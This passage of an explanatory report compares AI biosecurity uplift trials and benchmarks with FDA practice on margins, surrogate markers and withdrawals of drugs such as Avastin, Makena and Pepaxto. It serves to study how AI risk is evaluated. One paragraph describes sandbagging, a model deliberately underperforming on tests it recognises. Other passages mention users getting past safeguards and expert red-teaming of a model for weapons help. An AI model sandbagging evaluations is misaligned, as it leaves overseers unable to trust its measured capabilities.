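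A margin is the largest effect that would still count as harmless, and the testers set it before the trial. To support a claim of safety, the whole confidence interval must lie below the margin. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims safety. A small trial makes it harder for the developer to meet that burden, because its interval is wide.

Drug regulators have used margins this way. In 2007 a meta-analysis suggested that Avandia, a widely used diabetes drug, might raise the risk of heart attack. The FDA responded by recommending heart-outcome trials for new diabetes drugs (Mezher, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*, 2020). Under the policy in the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company had to show before approval that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. The limit for trials after approval was 1.3 (American College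 of Cardiology, *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development*, 2021). In slides for a 2018 advisory meeting, the FDA described the stricter limit as the one needed to conclude that there was "no unacceptable increase" in risk.

Active Site's upper limit of 2.62 would fail both the 1.8 and 1.3 thresholds. If models truly had no effect and 6.6% of novices succeeded, a trial would need about 860 people in each group for a 90% chance of excluding a risk ratio of 1.8, or eleven times as many people as Active Site recruited. It would need about 4,300 in each group to exclude 1.3.

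A trial with an easier task would need far fewer people, but an easier task can make the margin meaningless. In cell culture, the trial excluded a risk ratio of 1.8, since the interval ran from 0.97 to 1.62. However, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio would have been only 1.81 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. Testers therefore need to choose the margin and the task together.

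No agreed margin exists for AI uplift, and Hong and colleagues note the lack of consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, suggests in his post for METR that a future trial finding uplift of 15 percentage points would have clearer implications for policy. Active Site's upper limit of 6.9 points is well below that. But Righetti gave the 15-point figure as an illustration, after the results were known, so it cannot serve as the trial's margin. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who report benchmarks to state what would falsify their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance, and uplift trials need to do the same.

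The FDA's two limits no longer apply. In March 2020 the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance and issued a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). None of the completed outcome trials had found an increase in heart attacks and similar events, and some had found a reduction. The draft asks for safety data including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials and at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. If a specific concern arises before approval, a company may still have to collect enough cases "to exclude a meaningful degree of risk".

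The FDA asked every company for expensive evidence about a danger that no trial found, which a developer could cite as a reason not to set margins for AI. However, the agency relaxed the requirement after a decade of outcome trials on many drugs, whereas the evidence on novices in laboratories consists of one large trial and a few small ones. The agency's advisers also wanted heart safety data on more than events caused by blocked arteries. A margin protects only against the outcome it covers, so excluding large uplift for novices would not exclude it for experts.

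### Participants, elicitation and the control group

Hong and colleagues recruited novices, excluding anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, but half the participants studied a biological science. Participants averaged about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning, compared with a general average of 100. These capable students without laboratory training fit reasonably well with a threshold about people with a basic scientific education.

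The average result may still hide an effect on the most able participants. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, about 2% would have completed all the core tasks, but 6.6% did. This suggests that a few able people accounted for many of the successes, and a serious attacker may be more like them than like a typical volunteer. In cell culture, participants with higher reasoning scores did better in both groups, with no sign that models helped them more than others. But the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a difference of about twofold in either direction, and the other tasks had too few successes for a similar check.

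The trial also cannot show whether LLMs help experts. In the forum discussion *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, one commenter argues that randomising about 100 experts would probably deal with their varied abilities. Randomisation would make the comparison fair, but a trial with 50 experts in each group would still miss a rise in success from 50% to 70% about half the time. Righetti adds that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure.

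Elicitation is a larger weakness of the trial. After a short AI course, participants wrote their own prompts, and two of the 77 left within 48 hours without using the models. No participant had software to guide them through the work or connect a model to specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Righetti points out that other people may need months to build such software. If a developer has released a model's weights by then, nobody can withdraw the model.

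Contamination was a smaller problem in the control group. Active Site's firewalls blocked even the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Four people admitted to unauthorised AI use, which would have made the two groups more alike and pushed the result towards null, but they were too few to have hidden a large effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this kind of contamination among the main threats to such trials. Contamination will be harder to prevent as AI becomes part of ordinary search.

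Both groups could read online forums, but they could not post questions there or email anyone for advice, as people outside the trial could. This restriction probably lowered success in both groups. It might also have made models look more useful than they would be to a person who can ask a knowledgeable friend, so it is no reason to think that the trial understated uplift.

### Endpoint and duration

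The main outcome did not count partial success, so a participant who completed two core tasks and nearly finished the third counted the same as one who never started. Hong and colleagues had also preregistered an intermediate milestone for each task. In cell culture, 75% of the model group and 65% of the internet group reached it. In cloning, 29% and 24% did, and in virus production, 13% of each group did. In RNA quantification, which was not a core task, the rates were 18% and 9%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they suggest that the main outcome did not capture some of the models' help.

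The endpoint was also easier than the real task in some ways. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project, so the trial did not measure how much models help with either. The uplift there could be larger or smaller.

Uplift can also compound over a sequence of tasks. For planning purposes, Hong and colleagues assumed that models would raise success about 1.1-fold at cell culture and 1.5-fold at each of the other two core tasks, which together would more than double the share of people who completed all three. Their pooled analysis suggests that uplift on a typical task is probably below 2.6-fold, but that limit does not apply to a long project made up of such tasks.

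Participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks and were not allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions. In cell culture, half the model group had succeeded after 31 days, and half the internet group after 45. Most people failed at cloning and virus production, so eight weeks may have been too short to tell whether models helped. A longer trial would probably raise success in both groups and give the comparison more power. It might also let the internet group catch up, which would mean that the models had saved time without making anything new possible, so a threshold should state whether saved time counts.

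### Newer models and the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

By late 2026, an adjudicator would be ruling on models released a year or more after those in the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of model, user and task. In Active Site's trial, that configuration changed partway through, when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available. The null result is useful for judging a newer model only if the reasons novices failed still apply.

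In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined those reasons for molecular cloning, the task at which models seemed to help least. The team came from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a US research organisation, both of which had helped run the original trial. They read the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of participants who had access to models, and focused on how participants chose which of the supplied materials to combine, an early step that could be completed entirely at a computer.

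In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which seemed to show that most people failed because they lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used a wrong combination. When Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person by what they had used in their last attempt, they found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and another four had used the right one with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

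If novices failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, improved written advice would help them little, and the null result might hold for years. But the next model release could make the result outdated if they failed because models gave them wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly written prompts better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

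It is hard to say how much greater. If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with the actual 16% and the internet group's 18%. This is close to a best case for the models, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more skilled at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how many of the others would have failed even with a workable approach. If the others had succeeded at half the rate, about 24% of the model group would have completed the task.

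The recoding also came after the trial's result was known, and it focused on a step where the researchers expected models to be useful. This doesn't make the notebook evidence wrong, and the original coding clearly credited some people with correct choices they had not made. But the researchers picked the step partly because its answers were easy to check, and other steps might have shown more failures of practical skill. The 41% also describes only people who had models, so it is not an estimate of uplift.

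A better answer from a 2026 model also does not show that a novice would have acted on it. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, people often left a model's correct suggestions out of their answers. Participants with a better model would also have asked different follow-up questions and run into different problems later, and nobody can reconstruct those from old transcripts. The reanalysis gives an adjudicator a good reason not to apply the 2025 null result to a 2026 model, but it does not show that the newer model has crossed a threshold.

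To find that out, testers would need to give the newer models to novices. METR's post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so once testers have recruited participants, adding another model is fairly simple. Righetti limits the proposal to releases a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it still controls.

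## When the benchmark is low and the trial finds uplift

Markers can also miss a real benefit to patients. In chronic granulomatous disease, a rare inherited disorder, white blood cells called phagocytes make too little superoxide, a chemical that helps them kill microbes, so patients get repeated serious infections. In *Recombinant Interferon Gamma Augments Phagocyte Superoxide Production*, Ezekowitz, Orkin and Newburger found that interferon gamma, a protein that stimulates the immune system, raised superoxide production in a variant form of the disease. Doctors therefore had reason to expect that superoxide would rise in patients the drug helped.

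In *A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991), 128 patients received injections of either interferon gamma or a placebo for up to a year. Of the 63 patients on interferon, 14 had an infection serious enough to need a hospital stay and injected antibiotics, compared with 30 of the 65 on placebo. The interferon group had 20 such infections and the placebo group had 56. Superoxide production did not change significantly. The laboratory tests could have missed a small rise, but the drug probably protected patients mainly in some other way, which is one of the causes of surrogate failure that Fleming and DeMets list. *Long-term interferon-gamma therapy for patients with chronic granulomatous disease* (2004) lists interferon gamma with antibiotics and antifungals as a treatment that sharply reduces infections.

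Sipuleucel-T, a vaccine for advanced prostate cancer made from the patient's own immune cells, also had little effect on the usual markers. Kantoff, Higano and colleagues (2010), in *Sipuleucel-T Immunotherapy for Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer*, tested it in 512 men. Median survival was 25.8 months with the vaccine and 21.7 months with placebo (hazard ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.98). But the median time until the cancer visibly advanced was 14.6 weeks with the vaccine and 14.4 weeks with placebo. Levels of PSA, a blood protein used to track the disease, fell by at least half in only 2.6% of vaccinated men and 1.3% of those given placebo.

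Kantoff and colleagues suggest that the immune response needs time to slow a tumour, and that most of these men's cancers advanced before it could. They can't prove this, but they note that other treatments for this disease had extended survival without delaying progression, or done the reverse.

The vaccine nearly failed because of the marker. Two earlier trials had used time to progression as their main outcome, and neither found a significant effect on it, though the vaccinated men in one trial lived significantly longer. The investigators in the 512-man trial had also planned to judge the vaccine mainly on progression and pain, but they switched to survival before they learned who had received it. Under the original plan, the main result would have been null.

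Progression-free survival is a weak guide to overall survival for checkpoint inhibitors such as the lung cancer drug nivolumab. *Nivolumab versus Docetaxel in Advanced Non-squamous Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* (Borghaei, Paz-Ares and colleagues, 2015) compared nivolumab with chemotherapy in 582 patients. Median overall survival was 12.2 months on nivolumab and 9.4 on chemotherapy (hazard ratio 0.73, P = 0.002). Median progression-free survival was shorter on nivolumab, at 2.3 months compared with 4.2 on chemotherapy, although the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.92 and not significant.

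The median was misleading here because it describes only the patient in the middle. Nivolumab failed quickly in many people, and 44% had cancers that never stopped advancing, compared with 29% on chemotherapy. But when tumours shrank, the response lasted a median of 17.2 months on nivolumab and 5.6 on chemotherapy. After a year, 19% of nivolumab patients were alive without progression, compared with 8% of chemotherapy patients. Tumours also shrank in more patients on nivolumab (19% against 12%). Someone who had looked at tumour shrinkage, or at progression-free survival after a year, would have been less surprised by the survival result. An average benchmark score can mislead in the same way if a model fails most of the questions but reliably answers the few that matter.

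Patients and doctors in the nivolumab trial knew who was taking which drug. This casts little doubt on the survival result, because deaths are hard to miscount. Most uplift trials measure outcomes that are much easier to dispute.

### Why a benchmark can understate a model

A model may score low because it refused to answer. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on their own on virology design tasks, they counted each refusal as zero. This makes sense for measuring what the public can get from the released model, but it doesn't distinguish refusal from inability.

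Safeguards can make a model score far lower on a benchmark than it otherwise would. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and gave Fable 5 extra safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. A tester who ran a biology benchmark on Fable 5 might get a low score even though the underlying model could have answered most of the questions. The tester could not conclude from that score that the model would be of little help to someone who got around the safeguards.

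Testers may also get less out of a model than a determined user would. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, used standard supporting software to make a piece of code run 190 times faster, and experimental software to make it run 427 times faster. Anthropic also found a bug, which the scores alone would not have revealed, that had restricted some models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once. It reran the tests, and its earlier conclusions held.

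A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have learned to recognise tests, or its developer might have trained it to do badly on them. Anthropic tests several versions of each model, including one without safeguards, and reports the highest score. This guards well against refusals, but less well against sandbagging, since every version might do it.

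McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier complaints that readers of developers' reports often can't tell whether a low score comes from a lack of ability, weak elicitation or active safeguards. Under their standard, developers report the exact version they tested, the safeguards that were on and the methods they used to elicit its abilities. An adjudicator faced with a low score and a positive trial can use these details to request a quick check, in which the testers rerun the benchmark on the version that the trial participants had, with the same tools and no refusals. If the score rises sharply, the benchmark and the trial may not conflict.

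Other gaps come from the benchmark's design. Most benchmarks grade only a model's first answer to each question. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can underestimate or overestimate how much a model helps people, because a user can question several models for hours and refine a plan along the way. A model would score badly if its first answers were usually wrong, but it would still be very useful in a laboratory if it found the mistake once someone described the failed experiment.

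Sometimes the user has an ability that the model lacks. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to probe Mythos Preview for help with biological and chemical weapons. They found it quick at combining research from different fields, but poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. It preferred complicated methods to simple ones and seldom challenged a user's mistaken assumptions. An expert could reject the bad suggestions that a novice might follow, and keep the rest. Most of the specialists worked with the model towards plans that they thought had only narrow gaps, though closing them would still have taken considerable outside expertise. A low score on a benchmark of judgement could therefore be accurate for the model alone but misleading about what an expert could do with it.

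### Developers' trials with biology experts

In AI, the closest examples of a low benchmark score contradicted by uplift in a trial come from developers' own trials with biologists. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited people with biology PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence, and gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

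The 12 people with Mythos Preview reportedly earned an average of 0.64 of the available points, compared with 0.37 for the six who had only the internet. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview group's protocols as significantly better than the control group's. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people with Opus 4.6. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5 on a similar task, ten people with the model reportedly scored about twice as high as 11 people without it.

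Models still scored below experts on some benchmarks from the same period. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, reportedly scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, while experts scored 54%. Anthropic's trial found significant uplift, but the two results concern different companies' models and different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Mythos Preview's own scores were mostly high. It scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' 22.1%, and passed the level that Anthropic considers notable on two long virology tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, it also solved 82.6% of a set of bioinformatics problems that at least one expert had solved. It did worse than two earlier models at designing DNA that would get past screening by companies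 that make DNA to order. In designing RNA sequences, it outperformed three quarters of the human participants but not the best of them. Neither design task closely resembles writing a laboratory protocol.

So there seems to be no clean case yet of a model that scored low on a benchmark but gave people significant uplift on the matching task. Low scores are also becoming rarer. Anthropic left several biology tests out of the system card because Opus 4.5 had already reached the top of their range.

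Mythos Preview improved the protocols in the trial a great deal, but its group still averaged 4.3 critical failures, well above Anthropic's mark for notable performance of fewer than 1.8. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview and the best written with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. One is enough to ruin the procedure, so none of the 22 people in these two groups wrote a protocol that would have worked. Whether Mythos Preview "gave uplift" therefore depends on whether the threshold refers to better protocols or to working ones.

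The lack of successes isn't very reassuring either. If 22% of such people could write a working protocol with the model's help, a group of 12 would still have no successes about one time in 20.

The trial also gives little evidence that the biologists supplied what the model lacked. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview do the task alone, with extra tools, its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people who used it averaged. The best human protocol beat all five attempts, which had three to five failures each. This could mean that a few people do better with the model than it does alone, but it could also be chance, since there were more than twice as many people as attempts.

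Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons, and it kept the safeguards it applies for known ones. Its evidence included the protocol trial and another exercise, in which ten people with biology PhDs used the model to write plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Outside experts found technical gaps in even the best plans. Everyone in that exercise had the model, so the results don't measure how much it improved the plans.

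### Auditing a positive trial

A significant result needs as careful an audit as a null one, because a trial can show uplift that doesn't exist or overestimate a small effect.

Small samples are the most obvious problem. The ten people with Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than the ten with Opus 4.5, an older model. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over only three, which may explain some of the difference. Chance could easily explain the rest, because a few careless people can change the average of a group of ten.

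Small trials also overestimate the effects they detect, because only the larger estimates reach significance. If a trial has 50% power and its result is significant, the estimated effect will on average be at least 40% too large. Developers have still relied on small trials. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies with only 8 to 10 participants and report that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

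The number of comparisons the testers made also matters. With ten independent comparisons and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% if the model has no effect. A developer that tests several versions on several tasks, and counts both points and critical failures, can easily make ten comparisons. The adjudicator should ask which outcome was the main one and when the testers chose it. The sipuleucel-T investigators changed their main outcome before they knew who had received the vaccine, so they couldn't have picked the one that happened to look best.

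Participants in an uplift trial also know which group they are in, and Zhang and colleagues point out that no placebo exists for an AI model. People without a model may expect to fail and give up sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers reasonably argue that this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave those without a model little reason to persist with hard questions. Graders can also introduce bias if they recognise a model's writing style. In its account of the protocol trial, Anthropic doesn't say whether the graders knew who had used a model, or whether it assigned people to groups at random.

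If the control group is unusually weak, the model will look more useful than it is. Kantoff and colleagues checked for this problem in their vaccine trial by comparing the placebo group with those in other trials of similar patients. Median survival in those trials ranged from 15.5 to 21.7 months, and their placebo group was at the top of that range, so the vaccine's apparent benefit wasn't just due to a weak placebo group. Anthropic could similarly compare its six control participants with the 11 from the Opus 4.5 trial, provided it allowed for the different deadlines.

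The control group also has to match the baseline used in the threshold. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, before models were much help. The group with Opus 4.6 would be a better control for a threshold based on what a new model adds to existing ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview users did better on average than the Opus 4.6 group, but it claims a significant difference only from the internet group.

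Finally, most of these trials grade written plans, so their main outcome is a surrogate. Anthropic warns that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap, because experts find this procedure difficult to carry out. Models are good at writing complete and well-organised documents, which is part of what a scoring rubric measures. A model could easily improve the plan without making anyone better at carrying it out, so a positive trial of written protocols doesn't contradict the null result Hong and colleagues found in the lab.

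### What one significant result is worth

Suppose a model has scored low on a good benchmark, and an adjudicator therefore thinks there is a 10% chance that the model gives people real uplift. A small trial then finds significant uplift. The trial had 50% power and a 5% chance of finding uplift in a model that gives none.

Imagine 1,000 models in this position. Of the 100 that give real uplift, the trial would detect 50. Of the 900 that don't, it would wrongly flag 45. A positive result is therefore correct in 50 cases out of 95, and the adjudicator should now put the probability of real uplift at

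(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

The trial has raised the probability more than fivefold, but it is still not much better than a coin toss. The answer also depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What changes | Probability of real uplift |
|---|---|
| Nothing (10% prior, 50% power, 5% error rate) | 53% |
| The trial had 80% power | 64% |
| The prior was 30%, because the benchmark was a poor one | 81% |
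| Bias raised the true error rate to 15% | 27% |
| A second, independent trial is also significant | 92% |
| A second, independent trial is null | 37% |

Bias makes a large difference. If unblinded graders and a discouraged control group triple the false-positive rate, the same significant result leaves the adjudicator with a 27% probability that the uplift is real. A larger trial with the same flaws wouldn't fix this, because adding participants reduces random error but not bias. The prior matters about as much, and setting it requires the adjudicator to judge the benchmark. A low score from a model that was refusing questions is hardly a reason for a prior of 10%.

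These probabilities also include small uplift, so the probability of enough uplift to cross a threshold will be lower.

The quickest way to settle the matter is a second trial, but the figures of 92% and 37% assume that the second trial's errors are independent of the first's. If the same developer runs both trials with the same graders and the same kind of control group, both will probably have the same biases. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological risk for the later model Claude Mythos 5.1, recommends that the company run larger trials with human participants and work with third parties on independent risk assessments. For an adjudicator with one small positive trial, the independent work would probably be more useful than the extra participants.

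## How drug regulators ruled when a later trial contradicted the marker

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug based on a promising marker before anyone knows whether the drug helps patients. When the required follow-up trial fails to show a benefit, the company sometimes withdraws the drug voluntarily. In three cases up to early 2024, the company resisted and the FDA had to rule on whether to withdraw approval.

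### How accelerated approval works

The FDA issued the rules for accelerated approval in December 1992, at the height of the HIV/AIDS epidemic, when many patients would have died waiting for proof that a drug extended life. The rules built on the distinction between validated and "reasonably likely" surrogates, which Institute for Progress traces to Robert Temple, an FDA official in the 1980s. Congress put the scheme into law in 1997. The lawyer Kurt Karst (Karst (2011), in *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*) describes how it works:

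1. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening illness and offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments.
2. The company shows an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. An intermediate clinical endpoint, meaning an earlier event that should predict the outcome, can also serve.
3. The FDA approves the drug on condition that the company carries out a confirmatory trial with "due diligence".
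4. The FDA may withdraw approval if the trial fails to verify the benefit, if the company drags its feet, or if other evidence shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe or effective".

The word "may" means that whoever rules must decide both whether a ground for withdrawal exists and whether to act on it. The phrase "not shown to be" means that the FDA doesn't have to prove that a drug is useless or harmful, only that nobody has shown the opposite.

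The agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (the drug centre) proposes the withdrawal and argues for it against the company, but the FDA Commissioner, or an official acting in the Commissioner's place, decides. Until the end of 2022, a company could demand a public hearing, at which a panel of outside advisers questioned both sides and voted.

### Avastin for breast cancer

The FDA had already approved Genentech's drug Avastin (bevacizumab) for colorectal cancer when the company sought approval for metastatic breast cancer. In a trial called E2100, women took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without Avastin. Avastin lengthened median progression-free survival by 5.5 months, but overall survival did not differ significantly (hazard ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.05). The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but the agency approved the drug for breast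 cancer in February 2008.

Two more trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, were already testing Avastin with other chemotherapy drugs. Avastin could stay on the market for breast cancer only if these trials showed either a similar gain in progression-free survival or a gain in overall survival, according to the head of the FDA's cancer drug office (Pazdur, 2010, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*).

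| Trial and chemotherapy | Hazard ratio for progression | Gain in median progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 0.48 | 5.5 months |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 0.62 | 0.9 months |
| RIBBON1, taxane or anthracycline | 0.64 | 1.2 months |
| RIBBON1, capecitabine | 0.69 | 2.9 months |

Avastin delayed progression significantly in every row of the table, so the new trials did not contradict the marker outright. The dispute was about whether the delay was long enough to be worthwhile. Pazdur suspected that chance had inflated the 5.5-month delay in E2100, because the investigators stopped the trial after only 65% of the planned events. The harms were clearer, as Avastin raised the rate of serious side effects, including strokes and heart attacks, and between 0.8% and 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials died from it. Doctors had detected about 80% of the progressions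 by measuring tumours, mostly on scans, and Genentech had no evidence that delaying progression made patients feel better.

Many patients and families told the FDA that Avastin had worked for them. Pazdur replied that the patients had taken it alongside chemotherapy, so it was very hard to tell which drug had helped without a controlled trial. He accepted that some women might benefit, but nobody could identify them in advance.

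Genentech argued that Avastin might work best with paclitaxel. BioSpace's *Genentech Takes Another Shot at Convincing FDA to Keep Avastin Available* says the company proposed keeping the approval for that combination while it ran another trial, with a label steering doctors towards the most suitable patients. The new trial would use a biomarker to identify women likely to gain more. The drug centre answered that neither clinical nor laboratory evidence supported a special interaction with paclitaxel. MDedge reports that the centre also asked how Genentech would persuade women to risk getting a placebo when they could get the drug from their own doctor. If the new trial succeeded, Genentech could use it to apply again.

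Six advisers heard the case in June 2011 and voted unanimously against Genentech on every question. FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg agreed with them that November. Genentech wanted to keep the approval while it was uncertain whether the drug helped, but Hamburg wrote that "this is not what Congress intended" (quoted in FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto*, 2024). The FDA had accepted in 1992 that it would sometimes approve drugs that turned out not to work, and Hamburg called withdrawing approval "the essential counterpart" to taking that risk.

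Not all specialists accepted the result. *FDA Removes Breast Cancer Indication From Avastin* (2011) reports that a national panel of cancer experts had voted in July to keep supporting Avastin's use for breast cancer. In the trade press, RPM Report's *FDA's Avastin Breast Cancer Withdrawal Sets New Standard, Deters Drug Development* accused the agency of changing its standard after accepting progression-free survival in 2008. Pazdur's memo answers part of this charge, since the FDA had recommended overall survival as the endpoint for such drugs since 1999 and had told Genentech that the size of the gain needed confirming.

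But nobody had said beforehand how small a gain would count as failure. Hamburg did not set a minimum afterwards either, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Decision Leaves Lingering Uncertainty*. Genentech had a fair complaint about this, though a gain of 0.9 months would have fallen short of almost any minimum based on a gain of 5.5 months.

### Makena for preterm birth

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 on an intermediate clinical endpoint. In the first trial, fewer women on Makena than on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. That trial was not designed to measure whether their babies were healthier, which was the outcome that mattered.

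The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled nearly four times as many women. Makena had no significant effect on either main outcome (births before 35 weeks and an index of illness and death in newborns). It also did not reduce births before 32 or 37 weeks. PROLONG differed from CAST, where the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but patients died anyway. In PROLONG the effect on the marker disappeared, so the trial could not show whether delaying birth would have helped the babies.

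*Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) gives both sides' arguments. Covis, which owned Makena by the time of the hearing, conceded that PROLONG had not verified a benefit but argued that the trial had enrolled the wrong women. The first trial took place in the United States, while PROLONG recruited mostly abroad, including in Russia and Ukraine. The two groups differed in race, education, marital status, substance use and obstetric history. A smaller share of women gave birth early in PROLONG's placebo group than in the first trial's, which Covis said left PROLONG underpowered. Only 2% had a short cervix, which Covis offered as another sign of lower risk.

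The drug centre agreed that the women in the two trials differed, but it distinguished factors that raise a woman's risk of preterm birth from factors that change how well the drug works. It found no risk factor that altered Makena's effect in the first trial. If the drug had helped lower-risk and higher-risk women about equally in that trial, enrolling more lower-risk women in PROLONG could not explain why the effect disappeared. It then looked for a benefit among higher-risk women in PROLONG, including those with several risk factors, and found none. It also showed that the rate of preterm birth on placebo was within the range reported for American women with the same history.

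Covis tried a new analysis of 294 women who had joined PROLONG before their 20th week. It measured the time until delivery, up to 35 weeks, and Makena seemed to help more when a woman's last early birth had been more severe. The drug centre pointed out that this measure counted a stillbirth the same as a live birth. The centre then ran the same analysis on similar women in the first trial and did not find the pattern.

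One of Covis's points could not be settled because the first trial had not recorded how many women had a short cervix, so nobody could compare the two groups on it. That was arguably a gap in the case against Makena, but it didn't help Covis, which had to show that the drug worked.

The advisers voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena was effective. Covis then offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused and withdrew Makena and its generic copies in April 2023, effective immediately.

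Makena had been the only approved treatment for this purpose, but the FDA withdrew it anyway. Commissioner Robert Califf called it "tragic" that researchers had not yet found a treatment that worked, in a statement quoted by Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. The FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* explains that the agency would not have approved the drug in 2011 if it had had both trials, a test that avoids ranking one trial above the other.

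### Pepaxto for myeloma

In February 2021, the FDA approved Oncopeptides' drug Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide) for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had already had at least four other treatments. The evidence came from a trial without a control group, in which 23 of 97 such patients (23.7%) responded to the drug. None of the responses was complete, and their median duration was 4.2 months.

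Results from the confirmatory trial, OCEAN, reached the FDA only ten weeks later. OCEAN randomised 495 patients to Pepaxto or pomalidomide, an established myeloma drug, each given with a steroid. Median progression-free survival was 6.9 months on Pepaxto and 4.9 months on pomalidomide, but the difference was not statistically significant. Oncopeptides then reassessed 29 patients on pomalidomide whose apparent progression had not been confirmed. The original plan had excluded those progressions, and counting them made pomalidomide look worse and brought the P value below 0.05.

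| Analysis of progression-free survival | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Company, as planned | 0.82 (0.66 to 1.01) | 0.064 |
| FDA, original | 0.83 (0.67 to 1.04) | 0.112 |
| Company, after reassessing the 29 patients | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | 0.032 |
| FDA's check of the reassessment, company's counting rules | 0.80 (0.64 to 0.99) | 0.036 |
| FDA's check of the reassessment, FDA's counting rules | 0.82 (0.65 to 1.03) | 0.084 |

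The estimated benefit hardly changes from row to row, and the gain in median progression-free survival is never more than two months. But the result is significant in some rows and not in others, which is why the two sides had agreed on the counting rules before the trial.

But median overall survival was shorter on Pepaxto, at 19.7 months compared with 25.0 months on pomalidomide. The hazard ratio for death was 1.10 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.44), and 1.14 (0.91 to 1.42) with nearly three years of follow-up, but neither was statistically significant.

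Oncopeptides blamed the comparison drug, pomalidomide, arguing that progression and survival aren't correlated in patients who take it, so the survival result wasn't evidence about Pepaxto's safety. Peter Marks, the FDA official who decided the appeal, thought the published evidence showed a reasonable correlation between the two. OCEAN had also measured survival directly, so nobody needed to infer it from progression. Marks thought it more plausible that Pepaxto, which damages bone marrow, had left some patients unable to tolerate their next treatment. The drug centre had noted that the excess deaths were clearest more than 60 days after the last dose, which fits his explanation but doesn't prove it.

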